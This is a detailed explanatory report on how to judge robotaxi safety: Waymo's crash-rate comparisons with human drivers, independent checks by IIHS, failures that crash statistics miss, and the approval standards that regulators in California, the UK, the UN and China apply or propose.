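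Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does three-fifths of its driving downtown, human drivers on the same mix of streets would average 4.4. A fleet with one injury crash per million miles would then show a 77% reduction instead of 64%. The adjustment is fair because downtown driving is harder, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

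The real benchmarks for human drivers vary even more, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rates are 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco. Its reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%, against 71%) because human drivers have so many more injury crashes there.

Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for unreported injury crashes. It uses a federal estimate that 32% of these crashes are not reported to the police, so it assumes 100 crashes for every 68 on record, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without the adjustment, human drivers would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The air-bag and serious-injury benchmarks are not adjusted this way, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's reductions a little.

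In a September 2026 post, Waymo called it "unequivocal" that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the expected number of injury crashes minus the actual number, assuming one injured person per crash. Roughly 330 of the 841 come from the correction for unreported crashes. The correction is reasonable, but an estimate that depends so heavily on it isn't unequivocal.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments over blame and is the only practical way to use police data for millions of human drivers. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi's record is like one driver's. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi's crash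 rate with the first number would make the robotaxi look much worse than it is.

The mileage estimates are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day. Human drivers crash more per mile late at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison understates their advantage.

### What an independent study found

Waymo designed the comparison, wrote the papers and supplies the mileage. It also publishes its crash list and the miles driven in each small area of a city, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. The best check so far came in July 2026, when IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers from 2021 to 2024.

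To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, IIHS researchers removed comparable crashes from the robotaxi record instead of adding the missing ones to the human record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes how they read the incident narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that 22% of 736 crashes probably or possibly met that test. Sixty-four of these involved Waymo cars in driverless operation, which had covered about 50 million miles.

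Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over that distance. Even if the researchers had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's cars would still have had 36% fewer crashes than human drivers.

Some errors of that kind are likely. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to the crash narratives that companies write, and checked its answers against the other fields on the form. In 46% of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the model classified the crash as unreportable and the narrative didn't mention the police. The same thing happened in 18% of crashes with a deployed air bag. A reader who relies on these narratives will miss such details. It's unclear how much this affected IIHS, whose researchers also considered reported injuries and air bags.

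Waymo's city results differ from those of IIHS. San Francisco is one of the best cities in Waymo's figures, but IIHS found only a 35% reduction there, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the difference. If San Francisco drivers report fewer of their minor crashes, for example, they will look safer than they are. That would affect a count of all reportable crashes more than a count of injuries. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the company had only begun limited operation there in 2024 and the sample was small. Waymo's figures for Austin, now based on 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

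Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that robotaxi crash data are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Similarly, the president of IIHS said the current system wasn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues call their method "unsustainable" as the number of incidents grows, and they had to get the driverless mileage from Waymo, so no study of its crash rate is fully independent of the company.

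### Which crashes robotaxis avoid

Waymo's biggest advantage over human drivers is at intersections. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72. Kusano and colleagues also found the largest reduction at intersections. Many of these human crashes happen because someone runs a red light, speeds, drives drunk or looks at a phone, which the software rarely does.

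The advantage is much smaller in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, compared with an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of their injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

That 40% is some evidence against a suspicion raised by the braking recalls at Cruise and Zoox, that robotaxis might avoid hitting others by stopping so abruptly that others hit them. Waymo's cars are struck less often than human drivers, and would probably be struck more often if they did this a lot. Some of the 88 crashes may still have followed unnecessary braking.

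Air bags show the same pattern. Only about 13 of the 80 air-bag crashes set off an air bag in the Waymo car itself, so usually another vehicle took the harder blow or hit something else. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that set off air bags in its own cars, but this is less useful than the 82% figure for all vehicles, because a car struck from behind often doesn't deploy its front air bags.

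### Empty cars

Injury counts, like counts of flood deaths, favor robotaxis because the cars often drive empty. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes above a certain severity, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human-driven one. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in injury rates.

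If that ratio held for Waymo's full record and every empty car had carried a passenger, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would have been 72% instead of 82%. This estimate is rough because Jang's sample was small and trips with passengers may differ from trips without them.

Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in crashes that set off an air bag is also 82%, which is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the result.

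Empty driving also matters because it adds miles. Waymo argues that its cars would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This understates its case if robotaxi trips replace human-driven ones, because at an 82% lower injury rate, about five and a half robotaxi miles carry the same risk as one human-driven mile. But if a passenger would otherwise have walked or taken the train, the trip replaces no human driving, and every robotaxi mile adds a little risk.

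### Is the average driver the right comparison?

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in 20-year-old cars. Streetsblog's headline called the standard set by human drivers "way too low". A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver needs a comparison with sober professional drivers instead.

Waymo says it uses the average because it wants to measure its effect on current conditions, and because nobody publishes how many miles sober drivers or taxi drivers cover. Its page describes a partial substitute, a comparison of insurance claims that Waymo made with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall human-driven fleet. Against vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions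 were 86% and 90%. Owners of newer cars may also be more careful, so this second comparison partly answers the objection to using the average. But a claim against Waymo usually requires the company to be at least partly liable, so claims largely leave out the many crashes in which someone else hits its car.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with professional human drivers on Uber trips in San Francisco. Test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as the human drivers, and Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. But Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state by then, and Cruise about three-quarters of a million.

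Another objection is that Waymo pools crashes from years of different software. The company answers that researchers routinely pool data this way when they study safety technology, and that recent driving makes up most of the total because the fleet has grown. Both points are true, but an average over five years could still hide a bad release in the last few weeks. The statistical intervals also assume that crashes are independent, although cars that share a fault can fail together.

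The comparison covers only surface streets, so it can't show that the cars are safe on freeways. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles to include them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also say the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark comes from similar places, but it limits where the result applies.

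### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school at drop-off time. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and the child had minor injuries and walked to the sidewalk. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been careful enough for a school zone with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby, and the NTSB opened a separate investigation.

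Waymo claimed, based on its model of an attentive driver's reactions, that such a driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

The claim is plausible. With firm braking at 7 meters per second squared, a car slows from 17 mph to 6 mph in about 3.6 meters, and from 17 mph to 14 mph in about 1.3 meters. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-meter difference in 0.3 seconds, so Waymo is in effect claiming that its software began braking about 0.3 seconds before an attentive person would have. Computers often react that much faster than people.

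But the approach speed seems to be a fixed input to the model. Under the same assumptions, a person with the slower reaction who had been driving at 12 mph would probably have stopped before reaching the child. Many parents would slow down that much beside a row of double-parked cars outside a school, but many others wouldn't, and some would be looking at their phones. NHTSA is asking about judgment before the child appeared, which a reaction-time model doesn't measure.

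This is presumably one of the seven crashes in Waymo's statistics in which its cars injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected of human drivers. That comparison supports the company much more strongly than the simulation does, but it doesn't show whether the car should have been going 17 mph.

### Deaths

Fatal crashes are too rare for a comparison like the one for injuries. NHTSA (2026) estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. The required distance increases as roads get safer. At the rate of 1.02 that Potter reports for the first half of 2026 in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, it would be 294 million miles.

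Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to the first number, but they included fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo car and was then struck and killed by another driver. Nobody has suggested that the software caused the first crash, and it seems to have played little part in the second. A comparison that ignores fault still has to count both, because the human death rate also includes people who were hit while stopped at a light.

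At the 2025 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. Waymo has had two, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If no one else died, the fleet would need a total of about 570 million miles to show a lower rate than human drivers. It covered roughly 50 million in the spring quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach that total around the end of 2027.

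The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark. It divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle, although a fatal crash often involves more than one. If the average is 1.5 vehicles, a driver's rate of being involved in a death is about 1.65 per 100 million miles, and the mileage needed for a comparison falls to about 380 million. But the national figure includes rural highways, which are deadlier per mile than city streets, so using a fair urban rate might raise the required mileage again. Waymo doesn't report a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low.

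Waymo offers simulations as indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result makes sense, since the software doesn't drive drunk. But it is less relevant to the two deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars, where someone else hit the Waymo or the vehicles around it.

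### Zoox and Tesla

None of this evidence applies to other companies. IIHS found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox cars from 2021 to 2024, and some of the cars may have had safety drivers. IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate because Zoox doesn't publish its mileage the way Waymo does. Human drivers would normally have ten such crashes in about three million miles, so Zoox's record would be bad if its cars had driven one million miles and good if they had driven ten million.

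Jang's study is designed to avoid this problem by comparing the types of crashes a fleet has instead of the number. Every rear-end crash between two human-driven cars has one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1 for human drivers. For driverless cars it was 0.12, or about one striking car for every eight that were struck. Without Waymo, the ratio was similar, at 0.14, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.45. Most of the non-Waymo crashes involved Cruise, which no longer operates. The method also can't show whether a fleet has too many crashes of every type.

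Tesla's Robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, after the period IIHS studied. At first, an employee rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. A monitor who can stop the car prevents some crashes, so crash figures from monitored rides don't fully show how well the software drives alone.

Tesla's better-known figures are for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites about 5.1 million miles per major collision with the system on, compared with 0.7 million for an American benchmark, and 1.5 million miles per minor collision, compared with 0.23 million. The paper notes that such disclosures generally compare the system with average driving rather than with similar cars and drivers, and that they measure the software and the human supervisor together.

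A person behind the wheel can make the software look far safer than it is. If the software alone would cause a major collision every 50,000 miles, and the driver prevents 99 out of 100, the recorded rate would be one every five million miles. Without the driver, the cars would crash about 14 times as often as the benchmark. Nothing suggests that Tesla's software is this bad, but the published figure alone can't rule it out.

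Tesla's crash reports don't contain enough information to compare its robotaxis with Waymo's. Tesla withheld the crash narratives as confidential in the Robotaxi reports it filed in 2025, and both IIHS and Jang used such narratives to classify crashes. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. In October, it began investigating Full Self-Driving over cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Both inquiries mainly concern customers' cars, so they provide little information about how often the robotaxis crash. A comparison with Waymo would need driverless miles and full crash reports for the same kinds of streets.

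### Failures that leave no trace in the crash rate

Most of the failures that led to Waymo's recalls could have happened many more times without changing its injury figures at all.

| Failure | Why Waymo's published rates miss it |
|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | No contact with anyone |
| Entering a closed freeway lane | No contact, and the comparison leaves out freeways |
| Being swept into a creek | The car was empty |
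| Hitting a gate, a chain or a utility pole | Contact, but no injury and no reported air bag |
| Blocking an ambulance or a fire crew | Any harm comes from the delay, not from a crash |
| Provoking a collision between other vehicles | Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car |

Waymo has a sound reason for the last exclusion. Police records don't list a driver who causes a crash without being hit, so counting such cases only for robotaxis would be unfair. But if a robotaxi stops in a bad place and makes two other cars collide, the crash doesn't appear in the rate, although the company may have to report it to NHTSA. Waymo's only comment about stopped cars on its page is that it counts collisions with them.

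Hitting a gate or pole is a single-vehicle collision, a category in which Waymo has an almost perfect record. That record can be right even though the cars sometimes drive into a chain at 5 mph, because they rarely leave the road at speed and kill their passengers, as human drivers do. Waymo's main comparison with human drivers leaves out minor property damage, though its downloadable data include it.

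Even injuries could be hard to notice in the overall crash figures. If Waymo's cars had hit and injured ten children at school bus stops, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 81%. If all ten had been seriously hurt, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would have fallen from 95% to 78%, which a company could still advertise. Parents and regulators would not have accepted either result.

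The crash rates are still important, because having 15 intersection crashes instead of the 404 expected of human drivers matters far more than broken parking gates. But the rates can't be used to detect a particular fault. From April through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove into construction zones 13 times, one was carried into Salado Creek and another got stuck in Atlanta. The company's totals before and after that quarter suggest that its reduction in injury crashes over those three months was roughly 80–85%, about the same as before.

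## What should a new driving system have to show before it is allowed on public roads?

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but they have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. A regulator may face similarly mixed evidence about a new driving system, and its decision will depend on the standard it applies.

### Five standards and one closed lane

Suppose a robotaxi drives between two cones into a closed freeway lane, passes a road crew at speed and leaves at the next exit without touching anything.

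| Standard | Who supports it | Verdict on this car |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer injuries than the average human driver | Waymo, when it defends its record | The entry doesn't count, because it injured nobody |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, new UN rules | Fails, unless such entries are extremely rare |
| No disproportionate risk to any group | Draft UK safety principles, Philip Koopman | Depends on the danger to road workers, which nobody has measured |
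| Compliance with traffic law | California, draft UK safety principles | Fails, unless the car crossed the cones for safety |
| A reviewed safety case | The industry standard UL 4600, California, the UN rules | The company's argument has a gap that it must repair |

The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) compares several of these options. Two official law-reform bodies had proposed three standards: a competent and careful human driver, a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average human driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The 2024 Act uses the careful and competent driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

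The Act would also allow a stricter standard. The government decided against one in its June 2026 draft because nobody had defined one and the government expected extra requirements to delay cars that could prevent deaths.

"Careful and competent" still needs interpreting. A UK proposal to the UN, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the phrase, either by comparing the system with a model driver or by checking its behavior. The choice could affect whether a system that entered the closed lane passes. A model driver like the one Waymo used for the Santa Monica crash shows how fast an attentive person would have braked, but there was nothing to brake for in the closed lane. Checking behavior would identify the entry as a failure, because the draft UK principles include obeying temporary restrictions such as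 roadworks.

Obeying traffic law seems to be the clearest requirement, but California's rule includes an exception. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must certify that it designed its system to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the vehicle's occupants or other road users. Waymo's June recall filing suggested that its cars might have entered closed lanes because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A company could argue that the exception covers such cases, though this would be hard to defend if a crew was working in the lane.

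A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write and which first appeared in 2020, lists what the argument should cover and calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate. A company might claim that its cars stay out of closed lanes and support this with narrower claims, such as that the software recognizes cones in common layouts and treats a closure as more important than a merging truck. If a car enters a closed lane, the main claim is false even if there is no collision, and the company has to find out which narrower claim was false. This approach has a weakness because the company writes the argument, and an assessor may not notice a hazard it leaves out, such as a chain across a driveway.

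Of the five standards, the entry leaves only the average-driver one untouched. That standard also has the best statistics behind it, so regulators have good reason to keep it and add others.

### The argument for early deployment

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the best-known case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared projected road deaths if automated cars were allowed once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with deaths if the cars were held back until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them at 10% saved more lives in the long run under every set of assumptions the study tested, in many cases more than half a million.

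Suppose, for example, that human drivers would injure 1,000 people a year over the miles that robotaxis could take over. Suppose also that robotaxis are 10% safer than human drivers in their first year and improve by ten percentage points a year until they are 90% safer. Over ten years they prevent 5,400 injuries. If a regulator keeps them off public roads until they are 90% safer, and they improve just as quickly through testing, they start in the ninth year and prevent only 1,800.

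Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety means more than reducing total harm, and includes legal and ethical limits on how a car behaves. Koopman has long worried that a good average can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people. For example, a fleet that prevented 50 injuries to drivers but caused ten more to road workers would reduce total injuries, but the workers would have reason to object. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, similarly warned the UK government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

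Waymo has part of the evidence needed, because its cars have injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have over the same distance. But it doesn't publish a separate comparison for road workers or firefighters, and its recalls give more reason to worry about those groups.

Another objection is that an early scandal could damage public trust and lead to a ban. If the ban began in the fourth year, the robotaxis in the example would prevent only 600 injuries, and waiting would have prevented more. But even if a late start never led to a ban, waiting would prevent more injuries on average only if the chance of a ban after an early start were above 75%. Cruise's collapse shows that a scandal can end a company's service, but Waymo kept operating.

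Public trust may depend on government rules as well as on how the cars perform. The California State Assembly cites a 2026 poll by a road-safety group in which 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns.

Kalra and Groves make a strong argument against waiting years for near-perfection, but it's much weaker against a few months of testing before a launch. By Waymo's estimate, its cars prevent about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. If a new company with 100 cars were just as safe and drove each car as much as Waymo does, a three-month delay would lead to about five more injury crashes. Delaying a fleet of 4,000 for the same time would lead to more than 200. A delay for testing therefore does the least harm while a fleet is small, which is also when the company knows least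 about its cars' faults.

### What California now requires

California's DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. A company must first test with a safety driver and then without one. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase, and heavy vehicles 500,000 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

The 50,000-mile requirement can expose a very poor system, but it can't show that a system is safer than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two hours. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, so a system ten times as dangerous would still have a 15% chance of finishing without one. A system would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show, at 95% confidence, that it injures people less often than human drivers do.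 Even a system as good as Waymo's would fail that test about 40% of the time by chance.

The safety case therefore matters more, and it must cover functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety concerns faults such as a failed sensor. Safety of the intended function concerns a system that works as designed but handles a situation badly, as in nearly all of the recalls. The DMV can consult outside experts when it reviews the safety case.

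Before granting a permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The old wording required the vehicles to be "safe to operate on public roads". The new phrase "exacerbating injury" seems broad enough to include dragging a pedestrian after a crash, and perhaps delaying an ambulance.

Companies must also list conditions in which their cars can't drive reliably, and the rules name construction zones and wet roads as examples. So a company can get a permit even if its cars can't drive reliably through construction zones. But the cars must still recognize a construction zone to stay out of it, and Waymo's cars sometimes failed to do that.

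A permit holder needs new approval, an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles before it adds a type of road, an area or a vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The rules don't list software updates, so the August 2025 release that sent Waymo's cars past school buses would not have needed approval.

Several requirements apply after launch:

| Requirement | How it compares with past failures |
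|---|---|
| Staff must answer an emergency line within 30 seconds | In the San Francisco blackout, one call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes |
| After an emergency official closes an area, the company must tell its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes | Waymo suspended service 23 minutes after the city told companies to avoid an area. The rule sets no deadline for the cars to be gone |
| The company must report immobilized cars every quarter | The reports would have left out most of Waymo's stops in the blackout |
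| The company must report its mileage every quarter | Zoox's missing mileage kept IIHS from calculating its crash rate |
| Police can issue notices of noncompliance for traffic violations | The rules set no penalty for the violation |
| The DMV can restrict fleet size, roads, weather or hours | The DMV used this kind of power in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from freeways |

The immobilization reports can leave out many long stops, because a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, on site or remotely. Waymo would have had to report only about 60 of its 1,593 long stops during the blackout. Those reports would still be useful, because companies must state how long each car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

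Notices of noncompliance are also weaker than they sound. A company must pass each one to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. It can lose its permit if it doesn't, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). But the California State Assembly found it unclear what the DMV would do about the violation itself. The notices could still provide valuable data because they record failures that involve no crash.

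The DMV can also immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. It could use this power in a case like the floodwater recall, which Waymo filed before it had a final repair. But the threat of suspension might also lead companies to delay filing, perhaps until every car has the repair.

Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that these rules left the separate requirements for robotaxi passenger service unchanged. With two regulators involved, some questions can go unanswered by both. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as in the San Francisco blackout. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that safe operation on public roads was a matter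 for the DMV. The DMV had approved the expansion on November 21, 2025, a month before the blackout. The commission's staff did ask Waymo how it would protect passengers during a major disruption, and approved the plan in August 2026.

### Approval elsewhere

| Place | Who approves the driving before launch | Main standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Nobody, for cars that meet the ordinary vehicle standards | No unreasonable risk from defects | A performance standard is in development |
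| United Kingdom | The transport secretary | Careful and competent driver | The safety principles were still a draft in the summer |
| Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authorities | Competent and careful driver, no unreasonable risk | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 |
| China | Mostly city governments, under national guidance | Varies | The government suspended new permits after the Wuhan stoppage |

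US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. The transportation department has announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of the engineering body SAE to develop one, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Meanwhile, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on guidance about work zones, remote assistance, emergency responders and safety cases, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Other federal work mainly removes obstacles to automated driving. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) counts eight planned rules that would adapt existing vehicle standards to it.

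NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from those standards, such as Zoox's robotaxis, which have no steering wheel. In July 2026 Zoox received permission to operate 2,500 of them for two years under closer oversight, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how the agency can now start with tight operating limits for an exempted vehicle and change them as the software develops or problems appear. The agency cannot set such limits in advance for Waymo's Jaguars, which have ordinary driving controls, so a robotaxi can face closer federal supervision because it lacks a steering wheel, regardless of its driving record.

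Two bills in Congress would go further. The House's SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require companies to prepare a safety case, and Senator Edward Markey's Stay in Your Lane Act would limit each system to the conditions its maker has declared safe. Neither appears to have become law, and both lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) predicted that attention would shift from Congress to the agencies starting in August.

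The UK's ten draft safety principles include adapting to road and weather conditions and following instructions from emergency services. The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets would be too small to prove they had met it. The consultation on the principles ran until September 9, 2026, and a pilot program had begun that spring, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026).

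The global rules that were reported as adopted by the UN in June 2026 come in two sets. Draft Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals, including the UK, Japan and EU members. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. A parallel technical regulation is for countries outside that system, including the United States and China. A country that votes for it agrees to consider similar rules at home but doesn't have to adopt them.

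Under both, a company must have an audited safety management system, present a safety case and keep monitoring its cars after launch. It must also combine simulation, track tests and real driving, because regulators won't accept any one of them alone (Gardner, 2026, *UN Automated Driving Regulation*). The drafters chose to rely more on these processes than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but each approval authority must decide how much evidence about construction zones or floods is enough.

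China helped lead work on the technical regulation, according to the Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In December 2023, the country's transport ministry issued trial guidelines calling for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Western regulators have avoided setting such a ratio. Waymo had about one agent on duty for every 43 cars in early 2026, though the jobs differ, so the ratios aren't directly comparable. The Chinese guideline did not prevent the Wuhan stoppage.

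### Entry tests drawn from the recalls

Regulators and cities have already asked for companies to deal with several of the recalled problems, though mostly in general terms.

| Subject | Failure behind it | Existing rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lanes and ramps | Waymo's freeway entries | NHTSA's planned guidance on work zones, the UK draft |
| Floodwater | San Antonio and Atlanta | The UK draft, on weather in general |
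| Thin and moving barriers | Gates and chains | None specific |
| Human direction | School buses, hidden officers | NHTSA's planned guidance on emergency responders, the UK draft |
| Mass signal failure | The San Francisco blackout | San Francisco's call for joint rehearsals |
| Load on remote staff | The same blackout | China's staffing guideline, NHTSA's planned guidance |
| Retesting after updates | The August 2025 software release | UN rules on how carmakers manage updates |

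In a letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Roadwork, school buses and parking gates are not rare either, so a new system should have evidence that it can handle all of these. The specific tests described here are inferences from the recalls, and no regulator has adopted them.

A test of whether a car stays out of closed lanes should include other traffic, because Waymo's cars may have entered closed lanes partly to avoid other vehicles. The tester should have a truck merge toward the car as it passes a row of cones. Other runs could hide most of the cones, close a ramp with signs alone, or use moving patrol cars instead. By the statistical rule of three, a car that stayed out in 300 sufficiently different layouts might still enter up to 1% of similar closures. A fleet that passed 1,000 closures a week could therefore enter ten of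 them, so passing all 300 layouts would be the minimum for a small launch, and the company would need more evidence before expanding.

**Floodwater.** Testers can fill a basin on a test track with muddy water to different depths. The car should approach both slowly and at 40 miles per hour or more, since Waymo described its fault as limited to faster roads. Testers should count stopping for a puddle as an error, as well as driving into deep water, because a company could otherwise pass by making its cars stop whenever the road was wet. Driving into deep water is more serious, so the rule might allow one unnecessary stop in ten but no entries into water deep enough to float the car.

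A test of thin barriers would use breakaway chains, ropes, hanging cables and parking arms. Some arms should come down behind the vehicle in front, and some gates should start to close as the car approaches. Other runs would have only drizzle or exhaust ahead, to check that the company hadn't made the car so sensitive that it brakes when nothing blocks its path.

To test whether the car responds correctly to human direction, an actor dressed as a police officer stops it, and a truck then hides the actor for two to 30 seconds. On some runs the actor walks away while hidden, so the car must eventually determine that it can go. In school bus tests, other cars should drive past the extended stop arm while the robotaxi waits, as they did in Austin.

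A blackout tests the whole company, so the tester could send simulated requests for help to the real remote staff while the city's dispatchers call the company's emergency line. A larger fleet needs proportionally more remote agents unless its cars ask for help less often, so a regulator could limit the fleet to the size for which the company had passed the test. California's DMV can already restrict fleet size when a problem appears.

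Agents need to be accurate as well as fast, since the agent in Austin answered but was wrong. Companies could test this by mixing recorded clips with known answers into the agents' ordinary work. If each agent missed one active school bus in 100, and their mistakes were independent, two agents checking the same buses would both miss only one in 10,000. But a misleading camera image could fool both agents, so the clips should include some misleading images.

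**Retesting.** The company could be required to rerun these tests for each software release and report any new failures to the regulator, which would step in only if the failures were serious. This might work better than making regulators approve every release, which would delay urgent repairs.

If the tests are fixed, engineers may prepare for them instead of for the road. Volkswagen went further and programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner when they detected an emissions test. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly. Even then, the tests would miss hazards that nobody had thought of, which once included the towed pickup.

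### Can one system's record count for another?

Waymo's record shows that a driverless fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do on some city streets. The UK government cites Waymo's results but notes that they are specific to one operator and may differ across the industry. Its draft principles also require comparisons with human drivers to reflect similar places and circumstances, so even Waymo could not rely on its results from Phoenix alone to enter London.

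More of the evidence carries over between versions of one company's system than between companies. Faults also carry over between versions, as in Waymo's November freeway recall, which covered both its fifth and sixth generations. Knowledge of the hazards is the most useful thing to pass between companies. Every new company will face chains, floods and hidden officers, and can read Waymo's recall filings before it has similar failures.

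The transfer is especially uncertain for end-to-end systems, in which engineers train one large neural network, or several together, to turn sensor data fairly directly into driving. Tesla and the British company Wayve take this approach. When a Waymo car hit a utility pole, engineers could trace the crash to a damage score that was too low. An end-to-end system may have no such score. Its engineers might have to add examples of poles and retrain the network, which could also change how the car behaved around buses or cones, so retesting after updates would matter even more.

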